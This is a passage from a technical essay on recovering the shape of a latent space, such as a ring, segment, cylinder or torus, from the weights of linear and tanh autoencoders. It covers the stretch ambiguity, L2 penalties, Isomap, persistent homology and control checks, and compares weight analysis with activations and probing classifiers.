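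At the end of training W_out = U_N A, so Q = S − S⁻¹ with S = AᵀA. The eigenvalues s of S are the squares of A's stretch factors, and each satisfies s − 1/s = q for an eigenvalue q of Q, so the starting weights determine how much A stretches. If the starting weights are tiny, every q is close to 0, every s is close to 1, and A is nearly a rotation. If every q lies between −1 and 1, the largest stretch factor is at most about 1.6 times the smallest. To reach A = diag(10, 1), the network would have to start with Q = diag(99.99, 0), which requires very large decoder weights on one hidden unit and balanced encoder and decoder weights on the other.

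Starting weights do not have to be tiny for this to work. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) show in *From Lazy to Rich* that in very wide networks a common recipe, LeCun initialisation, makes Q approach a multiple of the identity matrix. Every direction then has the same s, and A only rotates and resizes the ring. Their exact account of the rest of training requires a hidden layer at least as large as the smaller of the input and output, so it does not cover a network that compresses, but Q is conserved whatever the hidden layer's size. Farrell's networks, with 100 channels and ten hidden units, are not very wide. A standard estimate for random matrices of that size puts the largest stretch factor at about twice the smallest, which a ring of 100 points should withstand easily.

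The conservation law also shows how slowly a weak penalty shrinks Q. With an L2 penalty of strength λ and a small learning rate η, Q shrinks by a fraction 4λη per step. For λ = 4 × 10⁻⁶ and η = 0.01, Q takes about six million steps to fall by 63 per cent. Farrell and colleagues trained with RMSprop, which adjusts the step size for each weight, so these figures do not apply directly to their training. Still, they show that a penalty in the training code does not guarantee that A has become a rotation.

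Real training takes steps of finite size on random batches, which makes Q drift. Once the network has found the principal subspace, the error on any example is perpendicular to that subspace. The encoder's gradient is then exactly zero, because backpropagation multiplies this error by W_outᵀ. The decoder's gradient averages to zero over the data but is not zero on a single batch, so each step changes only the decoder. The change is perpendicular to the decoder's columns and therefore makes them slightly longer. Over many steps the decoder's weights grow and the encoder's shrink, while the output stays the same on average. This means SGD moves away from the smallest weights here, contrary to Farrell and colleagues' suggestion.

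The weights grow unevenly across directions. For Gaussian data, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth find that the growth rate in each direction is proportional to that direction's variance multiplied by the total variance the network discards. Simulations with 20 channels and ten hidden units agreed closely with this. The growth cannot continue indefinitely, because larger weights make the loss surface steeper until the training steps become unstable. This happens at about the same value for every direction, s ≈ 2/(ηκ₁), so the stretching is most uneven midway through the process and should mostly even out by the end.

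On a ring, this drift does little damage. The same growth rates apply there, even though the data are not Gaussian, because the discarded part of the input has the same length at every angle. The two waves in a pair have equal variance, so they grow together. In the eight-channel network with N = 2, the octagon gets bigger. With η = 0.01 and batches of ten, its squared radius would double after about 27,000 steps. With ten hidden units and Gaussian tuning of width 0.5, slow waves would outgrow fast ones, but late in the process the largest stretch factor would be only about twice the smallest. Favouring slow waves also uncoils the loop, as a larger λ does.

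Rotations accumulate as well. Pashakhanloo followed linear autoencoders that kept training after they had converged and found that the code slowly turned. In a network with two hidden units trained on images of handwritten digits, the codes for the same digits at two different times differed approximately by a rotation. The variance outside the principal subspace drives this too. If the N kept directions have variance 1 and the m − N discarded ones have a small variance v, the rate of turning is about

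η³v²(N − 1)(m − N)/32.

The formula assumes that W_in is close to W_outᵀ. An unpenalised network will probably violate this assumption long before its code has rotated far, because the decoder's growth depends on η² and the rotation on the much smaller η³.

Rotation leaves the distances between decoder rows unchanged, so it does not affect the shape. But it may change the role of a particular weight or hidden unit over time. To compare two snapshots of a network, one should first rotate one set of decoder rows to match the other as closely as possible.

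### Checks on a trained network

A good first check is to compute W_in W_out, the N-by-N product of the two matrices in reverse order. Without a penalty, it equals the identity matrix at the minimum, whatever A is. With a penalty and an averaged loss, its eigenvalues are 1 − λ/κ for the directions that the network keeps. If the results clearly differ from these values, training has not finished and the formulas in this section do not apply.

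The next step is to compare W_in with W_outᵀ, for example by dividing ‖W_in − W_outᵀ‖ by ‖W_out‖. This ratio is 0.99 in the stretched eight-channel example and 0 for the octagon. *Loss Landscapes* tracked the squared distance between W_in and W_outᵀ during training on a small artificial dataset. The distance fell towards zero with a penalty on the encoder and decoder separately, but not with a penalty on their product alone or with no penalty.

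A large ratio suggests distortion but doesn't prove it, because a decoder that has grown equally in all directions also has a large ratio. The singular values of W_out distinguish the two cases. Without a penalty, they are the stretch factors of A, so they are 1 and 1 for the octagon and 10 and 1 for the stretched version. If they are all equal, the shape is intact. Otherwise, the largest divided by the smallest is the maximum factor by which A can have changed the ratio of two distances. With a penalty, the singular values should match √(1 − λ/κ), and any further spread comes from A.

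If A distorts the distances between the rows of W_out, the analyst can correct them. Multiplying W_out on the right by (W_outᵀW_out)^(−½) makes all its singular values equal to 1 and turns U_N A into U_N times a rotation or reflection. The analyst can also use the rows of the full product W_out W_in, in which A cancels. Without a penalty, the distances between these rows exactly equal those between the rows of U_N. In the stretched example, either method returns channel 2 to a distance of 0.38 from channel 1 and 1.0 from channel 6.

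So the L2 penalty is convenient but not necessary for reading the weights of a linear autoencoder when they are known exactly. The repair works less well when the weights contain errors, because it magnifies those errors in the directions that A shrinks. It also requires a linear network, because nonlinear networks have different symmetries.

A final check is to train the network several times from different starting weights and compare the repaired distances. The distances should agree across runs even if no individual weight does. If they don't, and every run has converged, the hidden layer probably has room for only some of a group of components with equal variance. On a ring, adding or removing one hidden unit fixes that.

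## Recovering the shape of the latent space from the weights

Removing any stretch makes the distances between the decoder rows meaningful, but the rows still lie in N dimensions, which is too many to view directly when N is ten. Farrell therefore maps the rows into two or three dimensions and compares the map with the space that generated the inputs. The dissertation credits the idea to a 2018 talk by Clay Reid, later a co-author of the study, on mapping brain recordings, connectomes and deep networks in this way.

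### From a weight matrix to a map

The procedure has six steps.

1. Treat the N decoder weights of each channel as the coordinates of one point.
2. Plot the points along their first two or three principal components for a first look.
3. Link each point to its k nearest neighbours, or to every point within a chosen radius.
4. Measure the distance between every pair of points along the links, taking the shortest route.
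5. Place the points in two or three dimensions so that the straight-line distances between them match the distances along the links as closely as possible.
6. Compare the resulting shape with the latent space.

The first step is to treat each neuron as the vector of its incoming weights, a common choice, as in *Topology of Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019).

Steps 3 to 5 are Isomap. *Construction of embedded fMRI resting state functional connectivity networks using manifold learning* (2020), which applies Isomap to brain scans, describes the aim as minimising the squared mismatch between two sets of distances. In the notation used here, this is

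Σ (d_G(i, j) − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs, d_G is the distance along the graph and yᵢ is the position of point i on the map. The standard algorithm solves a closely related problem with eigenvectors. Each eigenvector gives one coordinate of the map, and its eigenvalue measures how widely the points spread along that coordinate. The map uses the coordinates with the largest eigenvalues.

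An experimenter can do the last step numerically as well as by eye. On a ring, each point's angle around the centre of the map should match the channel's preferred value, apart from an overall rotation and possibly a reflection. On any of the four spaces, ranking the pairs of channels by distance along the graph should give nearly the same order as ranking them by true distance.

### Why PCA can show the wrong shape

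When λ is small, the singular values of W_out are all close to 1, so the decoder rows have about the same variance in every direction. Farrell notes that PCA will then return an arbitrary selection of directions.

For the eight-channel ring with N = 4, this can be misleading because the same weights can look like a ring, four clusters or a segment, depending on which waves PCA happens to return. If it returns the first pair, the plot is the octagon. If it returns the second pair, the plot has four points. If it returns the cosine from each pair, channel 1 lands on channel 7, 2 on 6 and 3 on 5, and the plot is a curve with two ends.

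The penalty helps PCA slightly, because it leaves slow waves larger than fast ones. But with Farrell's λ and the tuning width of 1 radian considered earlier, the singular values of the first four pairs differ by less than 0.1 per cent. Even small residuals from training can easily exceed that difference.

Straight-line distances are misleading too. In the eight-channel network, channels one, two, three and four places apart lie at distances of 0.80, 1.22, 1.16 and 1.00, so a channel is closer to the one opposite it on the ring than to one two places away. But each channel's two nearest neighbours are still the correct ones, so connecting every channel to those two gives a ring-shaped graph. Distances along this graph are 0.80, 1.61, 2.41 and 3.22, which are in the right order, and Isomap produces a regular octagon of radius 1.49.

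This depends on the number of neighbours. When all seven are linked, the distance along the graph is the straight-line distance, so Isomap becomes PCA, as *Manifold learning for brain connectivity* (2020) points out. The table gives the eigenvalues for the two pairs of waves.

| Neighbours per channel | One-cycle pair | Two-cycle pair | Map in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8 | below zero, so not used | octagon |
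| 3 | 2.3 | 2.1 | octagon, by a small margin |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | four points, with two opposite channels at each |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | arbitrary, as with PCA |

The third-nearest neighbour is the opposite channel, so including it creates a shortcut across the ring. With five neighbours, there are enough shortcuts that Isomap gives the wrong result, and the plot doesn't reveal the error.

A larger network allows a much wider range of neighbour counts. With 100 channels, ten hidden units and λ close to zero, adjacent channels are 0.066 apart. Any two channels eight or more places apart are between 0.43 and 0.52 apart, so at that range straight-line distance is almost no guide to their positions on the ring. Short distances are still reliable. With up to 14 neighbours per channel, every link joins channels within seven places of each other. The 15th and 16th neighbours are 22 places away, so linking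 to them creates shortcuts across the ring.

### The simulations

Farrell and colleagues trained autoencoders with ten hidden units on inputs from all four spaces. The hidden units used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), so these networks were nonlinear, unlike the ones in the mathematical analysis. They set the penalty to λ = 4 × 10⁻⁶ throughout and used 100 channels for one latent variable and 400 for two.

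For the ring, a PCA plot of the decoder rows suggested a periodic structure but did not always show it clearly, while Isomap produced an obvious circle in two dimensions. For the segment, PCA was again less clear, and Isomap gave a line whose ends did not meet. The two-variable cases needed three-dimensional maps. Isomap showed a cylinder more clearly than PCA did, and for two angles the group reports a torus.

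This is good evidence that the method can work beyond linear networks, at least for one mild nonlinearity. The segment also did not close into a loop, although the sine formula had placed its ends close together.

But the evidence is limited. The group judged these four results by eye, from plots with each point coloured by its known place in the latent space. The colours make it easy to see whether neighbouring channels are together, but someone analysing an unknown network would not have them. For the torus, the colours follow only one of the two angles, so the plot is a weaker check on the other angle.

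A three-dimensional map of a torus is also hard to judge. Swapping the two angles leaves an ideal torus unchanged, so the four leading coordinates, two for each angle, are tied. The map has to leave out one direction, and if that direction belongs to the second angle, the map looks like the wall of a cylinder with two layers of points. A reader could easily mistake it for an actual cylinder.

The main simulations also cover only one penalty strength, one nonlinearity and one family of tuning curves. Farrell does not report how many training runs produced each picture, and marks some supporting claims "data not shown", including the numerical tests of the gap between the segment's ends and the observation that white-noise inputs produce no ring in the activations.

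In the abstract of the 2021 journal article, the question is about artificial networks as well as connectomes. Farrell's dissertation has the more useful additions to the first draft of the study. In it, Farrell measures how ring-like the weights are, starts training from deliberately distorted weights, and varies the number of hidden units. The appendix has Isomap pictures of both weight matrices for all four spaces after training without a penalty.

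### Counting loops

Persistent homology counts loops in a set of points without relying on judgment by eye. It links any two points closer than r, fills in every triangle whose three sides are all present, and increases r from zero. A loop appears when the links close around an empty middle, and disappears when r is large enough for triangles to cover that middle. A loop that lasts over a wide range of r probably reflects the overall shape, while a short-lived one is usually an accident of where the points fell.

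Farrell turns this into a score called circleness. Isomap first maps the weights to two dimensions, and persistent homology then finds the two longest-lived loops. The score is

(longest lifespan − second-longest lifespan) / value of r at which the longest-lived loop disappears.

If there is only one loop, the second lifespan counts as zero. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a dense, even ring scores close to 1.

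A perfect ring can score much lower if it has few points. With the triangle rule above, the loop in a regular octagon of radius 1 appears at r = 0.77 and disappears at r = 1.85, which gives a circleness of 0.59. A regular polygon with 100 corners scores 0.96. One should therefore compare scores only between networks with the same number of channels, or compare each score with the best possible score for its m.

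Farrell used circleness to test how much distortion training can undo. Farrell multiplied the largest singular value of both W_in and W_out by five, then trained the network for 60 passes through the data, with and without the penalty. The decoder recovered quickly in both cases and reached a circleness close to 1. The encoder recovered only with the penalty, and an Isomap plot of its weights trained without the penalty did not show the ring. The same difference appeared across a range of hidden-layer sizes.

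The encoder probably did worse because the inputs are smooth. Part of a hidden unit's encoder weights may alternate rapidly from one channel to the next. Because the tuning curves are smooth, this part cancels out in W_in x, so it has no effect on the loss and its gradient is zero. Without a penalty, it stays roughly at its initial value and scatters the points around the ring. The same pattern in the decoder would cause errors in the output, so training removes it. The formula A⁻¹U_Nᵀ for the optimal encoder therefore describes only the part of W_in that affects W_in x. For a network trained without a penalty, W_out is the better place to start the analysis.

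Farrell also tracked the distortion directly, as the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest. This ratio can miss some distortion. If W_out is squashed to a fifth of its width in only one direction, its two largest singular values are still equal, so the ratio is 1, while the matching encoder has a ratio of 5. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest would show the distortion in both.

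Another weakness of circleness is that it depends on Isomap. If the neighbour graph wrongly joins the two ends of a segment, Isomap produces a ring and the score is high. Counting loops in the original N dimensions avoids this, provided there are enough channels. In the 100-channel ring, the loop forms at r = 0.066 and lasts at least until 0.43, when the first links across the ring appear. The method fails with eight channels, because the loop forms at 0.80 and the links between opposite channels create four more loops at 1.00.

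Loop counts also cannot distinguish all four spaces. A segment has no loops, and a torus has two independent loops and encloses a hollow, but a ring and a cylinder each have one loop. To tell those two apart, the analyst needs to know whether the points near each channel spread along a line or over a surface. Farrell reports circleness only for the ring.

Other researchers have also found loops in weights that were not designed to contain them. In *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) trained more than a thousand convolutional networks, which classify images by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, over them. They found simple global structures in the weights of layers 1 to 13 and tracked how these changed during training. *Topology of Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* describes structures from this line of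 work as circular clouds of 3-by-3 filters. These results make it less likely that the ring is peculiar to Farrell's set-up, although no one had fixed a latent variable in advance to check them against. They also do not carry over easily to every kind of network, since *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that analysing the raw weights of large language models this way yields only limited insight.

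### Controls

An analyst who finds a ring in a trained network should repeat the procedure on the same network's starting weights. These are random, so the map should be a shapeless cloud and no loop should last much longer than the others. If a ring appears here too, training did not produce it. One set of random weights may produce a fairly long loop by chance, so it is better to draw a few hundred sets and count how often their longest loop lasts at least as long as the trained network's. Farrell shows a map of the encoder's starting weights for only one case.

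The next control is to shuffle the trained weights within each column of W_out separately, so that every hidden unit keeps the same set of weights but has them assigned to different channels. This destroys any relation between neighbouring channels. Shuffling whole rows would only renumber the channels and leave the ring intact. If the score hardly drops after the column shuffle, it was measuring the distribution of weight sizes.

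Rieck and colleagues proposed a better-known score, "neural persistence", in 2019 to summarise the topology of one layer's weights, and found higher values in networks trained with several kinds of regularisation. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, describes later work showing that the score closely follows the variance of the weights, which is much simpler to calculate and may be just as useful.

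Shuffling whole rows is useful when the experimenter knows the preferred values, because it shows how much agreement between the map and the latent space to expect by chance. A map can contain a perfect ring and still have the channels in the wrong order, and only a comparison with this chance level would reveal the error.

An analyst comparing runs from different random seeds should report each one, because an average can hide a case in which half the networks have a clear ring and the others have none. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026), which follows the persistent homology of weights during training, plots a separate path for each seed next to the average. It links two measurements in a diagram only if their association has the same direction in at least four seeds, a threshold it describes as exploratory. If only some of an autoencoder's runs show a ring,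 the likely cause is again unfinished training or a split group of equal components.

Varying the neighbour count takes little computation because it requires no new training. With too few neighbours, the graph splits into separate pieces, and some programs then map only the largest piece or add links to join the pieces. With too many, shortcuts appear and the shape changes suddenly, as it did at five neighbours in the eight-channel network. A trustworthy ring should appear across a range of neighbour counts. For the ideal 100-channel ring, that range goes up to 14, so a ring that appears at six neighbours but not at five or seven would be suspicious.

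Finally, the analyst can add random errors to the weights to see how large they must be to destroy the shape. Independent errors with standard deviation s add 2Ns² on average to the squared distance between any two rows. In the 100-channel network, a typical decoder weight has size 0.1 and the squared distance between adjacent channels is 0.0043. Errors of 10 per cent add 0.002, and most channels keep the same nearest neighbours. Errors of 50 per cent add 0.05, about twelve times the squared distance between adjacent channels. Channels several places apart then look as close as adjacent ones, and a two-neighbour graph may break into pieces, although a graph with six or eight neighbours might still follow the ring.

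Adding errors to the weights of a simulated autoencoder only tests robustness, but connectome data already contain errors. Farrell suggests combining persistent homology with Isomap to handle them, but leaves open whether the latent structure can be recovered when synapse strengths are uncertain.

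## Comparing weights with hidden activations and probes

Farrell and colleagues plotted the hidden activations as well as the weights and found a ring in both, but the two rings mean different things. Each point in the activation plot is an input sample, so the ring means that the samples run through a cycle of states. The ring in the weight plot means that the channels have a cyclic order, because each point there is a channel.

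*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for recordings of neurons. Stimuli can be plotted as points according to the responses they cause, or neurons can be plotted according to the stimuli they respond to. Bertram and colleagues trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, and gave some of them an extra loss that pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent. RSA and CKA, two standard measures that compare how networks arrange stimuli, showed no significant change, but a measure that compares how they arrange neurons fell from 0.96 to 0.50.

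### Weights as responses to unit inputs

Let e_k be the input with a 1 on channel k and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a matrix by e_k picks out its k-th column, so

W_in e_k = column k of W_in.

In a linear encoder without biases, column k of W_in is the hidden response to a unit input on channel k alone. Plotting the hidden activations for all m unit inputs therefore gives the same plot as the encoder's weights. A bias shifts every point by the same amount. After training with an L2 penalty, W_in = W_outᵀ, so the columns of W_in are also the rows of the decoder matrix W_out. With a tanh encoder, the activations for the unit inputs give a nonlinearly distorted version of the weight plot.

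The two readings of a linear encoder therefore differ only in the inputs supplied. The unit inputs are very unlike the training data, since no moving object excites one direction-selective channel and leaves its neighbours silent. A real input excites many channels at once, and its activation is a weighted sum of the weight points:

h(θ) = Σ_k g_k(θ) · (column k of W_in).

This sum changes the relative sizes of the waves. Take the eight-channel ring with four hidden units and W_in = U₄ᵀ. In the weights, both pairs of waves have the same radius, 0.5. The activations are

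h(θ) = (2.83 cos θ, 2.83 sin θ, 1.41 cos 2θ, 1.41 sin 2θ),

so the slow pair is now twice as large as the fast pair. The effect on distances is considerable.

| Separation on the ring | Distance between two channels (weights) | Distance between two samples (activations) |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.80 | 2.95 |
| 90° | 1.22 | 4.90 |
| 135° | 1.16 | 5.60 |
| 180° | 1.00 | 5.66 |

Straight-line distances are in the right order between activations but not between weights. PCA on the activations finds the slow pair first, because the variance along each direction is the variance κ of the data. The variances of the weights don't order the directions this way, which is probably why Farrell and colleagues needed Isomap for the weights but could show the ring in the activations with an ordinary PCA plot. An experimenter can also make the activation curve as dense as necessary by supplying more samples,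 but the weight plot never has more than m points.

### Why white noise hides the ring

Farrell and colleagues note that if the trained network receives white noise, with an independent random value in each channel, the ring disappears from the activations but remains in the weights.

If the input is white noise with variance s² in every channel, the hidden activations of a linear encoder have covariance s² W_in W_inᵀ. With W_in = U_Nᵀ, this is s² times the identity matrix, so the activations form a round cloud in N dimensions. If the ambiguity A has stretched the code, the cloud is an ellipsoid. Neither cloud contains a ring, because patterns that correspond to an angle are no more likely in white noise than other patterns.

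The experimenter can still recover the ring by recording which input produced each activation. The average of h xᵀ over many noise samples is s² W_in, because products of different channels average to zero. Neuroscientists call this method reverse correlation. In a noiseless linear network, averaging is unnecessary because any m linearly independent inputs determine W_in exactly, and the unit inputs are the most convenient set.

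The training inputs may determine only part of W_in, as in the eight-channel example, where they span only four of the eight dimensions. An encoder trained without a penalty keeps the rest of W_in from its starting weights.

### A ring in the activations but not in the weights

The opposite case is also possible. The following example is a new calculation, not a published result. Let

x = M (cos θ, sin θ)ᵀ,

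where M is an m-by-2 matrix of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. A single angle still generates every input, and the inputs still form a closed loop. Two hidden units are enough to reconstruct them perfectly.

When m is large, the two columns of M are nearly perpendicular and both have length close to √m, so U₂ is close to M/√m, apart from a rotation. With W_in = U₂ᵀ, the activations are roughly √m (cos θ, sin θ), which trace a circle. But the decoder row of channel k is roughly row k of M divided by √m, which is a pair of random numbers. The rows for a hundred channels form a shapeless cloud that is densest in the middle.

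Each channel does prefer an angle. Its response has the form r_k cos(θ − φ_k), and its weight point lies in the direction φ_k at a distance from the origin proportional to r_k. The points would lie on a circle if all the r_k were equal, but they fill the middle because the r_k vary randomly. Dividing every row by its length would prove nothing, because this turns any two-dimensional cloud around the origin into a circle.

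No other way of processing these weights will help either, because a linear autoencoder's optimal weights depend on the inputs only through their mean and covariance. Suppose we replace (cos θ, sin θ) with points spread evenly over a filled disc of radius √2. The mean is still zero and the variance along each axis is still ½, so the same weights are optimal whatever the penalty, even though the latent space now has two dimensions and no loop. The activations do differ, forming a ring in the first case and a filled disc in the second.

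The same fact can produce a ring in the weights even when no angle generates the inputs. Suppose 100 thermometers stand around the shore of a lake, and their readings vary randomly but smoothly from one to the next. If the covariance of two readings depends only on how far apart the thermometers are, the covariance matrix is circulant and the decoder rows form a ring, just as with tuning curves. If the readings are also Gaussian, the activations form a Gaussian cloud even on the training data, and the ring in the weights reflects only the positions of the thermometers.

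| Network trained on | Inputs shown afterwards | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves on a ring | The same kind | Loop | Loop |
| Tuning curves on a ring | White noise | Cloud | Loop |
| A random mixture of cos θ and sin θ | The same kind | Loop | Cloud |
| Smooth random readings around a shore | The same kind | Cloud | Loop |

The weights of a linear autoencoder thus show the shape of the latent space only when the channels are tuned to places along it and each input corresponds to one such place. Farrell's inputs meet both conditions by construction. With unfamiliar data, the activations can help check whether each input corresponds to one place.

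### What a probe measures

Many researchers train a probe to predict a chosen variable from the activations, rather than looking for a shape in them. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of image networks, without changing the networks. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 per cent on the raw input to 31 per cent near the end.

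The probes measured how easily a linear classifier could use the information in each layer, not how much information the layer contained. Each layer computes its output from the previous one, so it can lose information about the label but cannot add any. Alain and Bengio also probed an untrained network on handwritten digits and found that its random layers cut the probes' error from 8 to 2 per cent. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence of learning without an untrained network's score for comparison.

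Autoencoders on a ring are an extreme case, because a probe can succeed before any training. The probe should predict cos θ and sin θ, since the angle itself jumps from 360° to 0°. In the eight-channel example, the inputs span four dimensions. Four hidden units with random weights almost always preserve all four, so a linear probe recovers cos θ and sin θ perfectly while the weights still form a cloud. With two hidden units, the probe does show an effect of training, because a random encoder mixes four waves into two numbers and training isolates the slow pair.

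A powerful probe may also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with activations from ELMo, an early language model. The probe's main task was to predict a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They called the difference between the probe's accuracy on the main task and on the control task selectivity.

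| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe was 0.1 percentage points more accurate on the real task and more than 21 points more accurate on the meaningless one. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

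A ring version of the control task would assign a random target value to each of 36 fixed angles. A linear probe on ten hidden units that carry the first five pairs of waves would explain all of the variance in cos θ and, on average, 29 per cent of the variance in the random targets. The average is 29 per cent because the probe's ten weights can fit 10 of the 35 independent ways in which 36 values can vary around their mean.

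*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation cannot contain information about a random task. It tested a probe that prompts the language model itself, and the probe reached 74 per cent on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids the control task and counts how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The probe's complexity adds to that count.

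A poor score can also mislead. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that a variable may be present even when a linear probe fails to find it. For example, if an experimenter overlooks the jump and trains the probe to predict θ as a number from 0 to 360, the best linear probe on a perfect circle of activations explains only 61 per cent of the variance. With five pairs of waves, it explains 89 per cent, and its largest errors are near the jump. In both cases, the activations contain all the information needed to determine θ.

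In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) adds that probing results depend on the choice of dataset, and that researchers must decide in advance which variable to look for. Applying Isomap to the weights avoids that decision until the analyst has to name the variable. Belinkov's main objection is that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so its success shows that the activations contain a property, but not that the network uses it. In one study that Belinkov reviews, probes could learn a property even when it was useless for the network's original task.

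### Probes and the stretch A

A probe without a penalty is unaffected by the ambiguity that distorts the weights. Replacing W_in with A⁻¹W_in turns each activation h into A⁻¹h. If the old probe predicted wᵀh, a new probe with weights Aᵀw predicts

(Aᵀw)ᵀ A⁻¹h = wᵀh.

The predictions are all unchanged, so the best achievable accuracy is too. Distances between activations can change, however. In the eight-channel ring with two hidden units, A = diag(10, 1) turns the circle of activations into an ellipse. The samples at 0 and 180 degrees are now 0.57 apart instead of 5.66, while those at 90 and 270 degrees stay 5.66 apart. The same A stretches the decoder rows along the axis where it compresses the activations. The probe for cos θ is still perfect once its weight increases from 0.354 to 3.54.

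Measures for comparing whole networks also differ in which transformations affect them. Canonical correlation analysis is unaffected by any invertible A, whereas CKA and Procrustes distance are unaffected only by rotations, reflections and, in some versions, changes in overall scale. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) showed that these measures are closely related to probes. CKA and canonical correlation, for example, measure how well the best linear readouts of two networks agree, averaged over many possible tasks.

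Ignoring the stretch also has a cost, as Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found. Consider one principal direction of the activations, with variance v and covariance c with the target. The probe's weight along it is

w = c / (v + ρ/n),

where n is the number of samples and ρ is the strength of an L2 penalty on the probe. Even if the direction has nothing to do with the target, a finite sample will give it a small covariance by chance. Without a penalty, dividing by a tiny v turns that small covariance into a large weight. The probe may then point mostly along directions in which the activations hardly vary.

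The group tested whether such probes find directions that the network uses. In a small transformer with an exactly known latent variable, the unpenalised probe predicted the variable with an error of 0.00009, against 0.004 for a penalised one. They then moved the activations along each probe's directions and checked whether the outputs changed as they should. In this test, the error was 0.21 for the unpenalised probe and 0.002 for the penalised one. In Llama-2-7B, a language model, using the unpenalised probe to change a person's apparent birth year worked no better than leaving the activations alone, while a penalised probe roughly halved the error. A penalty that was too strong made the results worse again.

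For an autoencoder, this remedy makes the probe's result depend on the stretch again. In the two-unit example with ρ/n = 0.1, the probe explains more than 99.9 per cent of the variance in both cos θ and sin θ on the circle. After the stretch, it explains 49 per cent for cos θ, although the network computes the same outputs. Low variance in a hidden direction may result from A alone, so an analyst should remove the stretch before penalising a probe. Swapping a hidden unit's value between two inputs doesn't have this problem here. The stretch makes the first unit's activations ten times smaller, but its decoder weights are ten times larger, so the swap changes the output by the same amount.

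Researchers also test whether a network uses a variable by deleting the probe's direction and measuring how much worse the network performs. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that the deletion usually leaves the information in place. In small sequence models, a new probe trained after the deletion was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly until no linear probe did better than chance. In two pretrained models, this removed 71 and 89 per cent of task accuracy, whereas deleting random subspaces of the same size removed less than 3 per cent.

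But removing everything a linear probe can find does not always remove the variable, a limitation that Jiang acknowledges. In a ring autoencoder with ten hidden units, deleting the slow pair of waves leaves a linear probe for cos θ with nothing to work on. A probe that can multiply activations recovers it exactly from the next two pairs, since

cos θ = cos 3θ cos 2θ + sin 3θ sin 2θ.

### The same outputs from different activations

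Hidden activations can change while a network's outputs stay the same, so they may not reflect its function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out when they do for linear networks with one hidden layer, trained to map inputs to given targets. They described every pair of weight matrices that minimizes training error and distinguished four overlapping classes. For each class, they asked whether the training data determine the similarity matrix, which holds the inner product of the hidden activations for every pair of inputs.

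| Class of solution | What it minimises besides the error | Similarity matrix determined by the data? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | The size of the overall map W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activations and output weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | All the weights | Yes |

In the first two classes, the hidden activations are almost arbitrary. Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the activations form the outline of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly. In the last two classes, the activations are determined up to a rotation or reflection, which leaves the similarity matrix unchanged. But the similarity matrix differs between these two classes, so two networks that compute the same function can have activations that don't match perfectly, even if both have small norms.

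The group also moved networks at random through the set of optimal weights. A linear decoder trained on the initial activations soon stopped working, although the networks' outputs on the training data had not changed. A probe trained on one snapshot of a network therefore needs refitting before it is used on another snapshot.

Noise may explain why real networks do not have arbitrary activations. If the noise is in the inputs, the extra error is proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², the squared size of the overall map. This favours least-squares solutions but does not determine how the map is divided between the two layers, so the activations can still vary. If the noise is in the weights, the extra error depends on ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the sum of the squared sizes of the activations and the output weights. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this sum, so robustness to weight noise fixes the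 similarity matrix of the activations.

In nonlinear networks trained on handwritten digits, Braun and colleagues again reshaped the activations into a picture without changing the predicted classes on the training set. Adding redundant hidden units or rescaling existing ones made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights, as the linear theory suggests.

Their theorems assume that the hidden layer is at least as large as the smaller of the input and output layers, which isn't true of an autoencoder that compresses. Such an autoencoder also has less freedom, because it has no spare hidden units at the optimum and only the invertible matrix A can vary. A can turn a circle into an ellipse but not into an arbitrary shape.

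The two kinds of noise can be worked out for this case directly. With W_out = U_N A and W_in = A⁻¹U_Nᵀ, small input noise of variance s² adds s²N to the error for every A, so it has no effect on the choice. For small noise in the weights, suppose A stretches the i-th principal direction by aᵢ. With suitably scaled noise levels, the extra error is proportional to

Σᵢ (aᵢ² + κᵢ/aᵢ²),

apart from a constant, and is smallest when aᵢ² = √κᵢ. In the eight-channel ring, the variances are 4 and 1, so the slow pair in the decoder would be 1.41 times as large as the fast pair. Noisy weights would thus remove the harmful stretches, as an L2 penalty does, and would also uncoil the loop a little.

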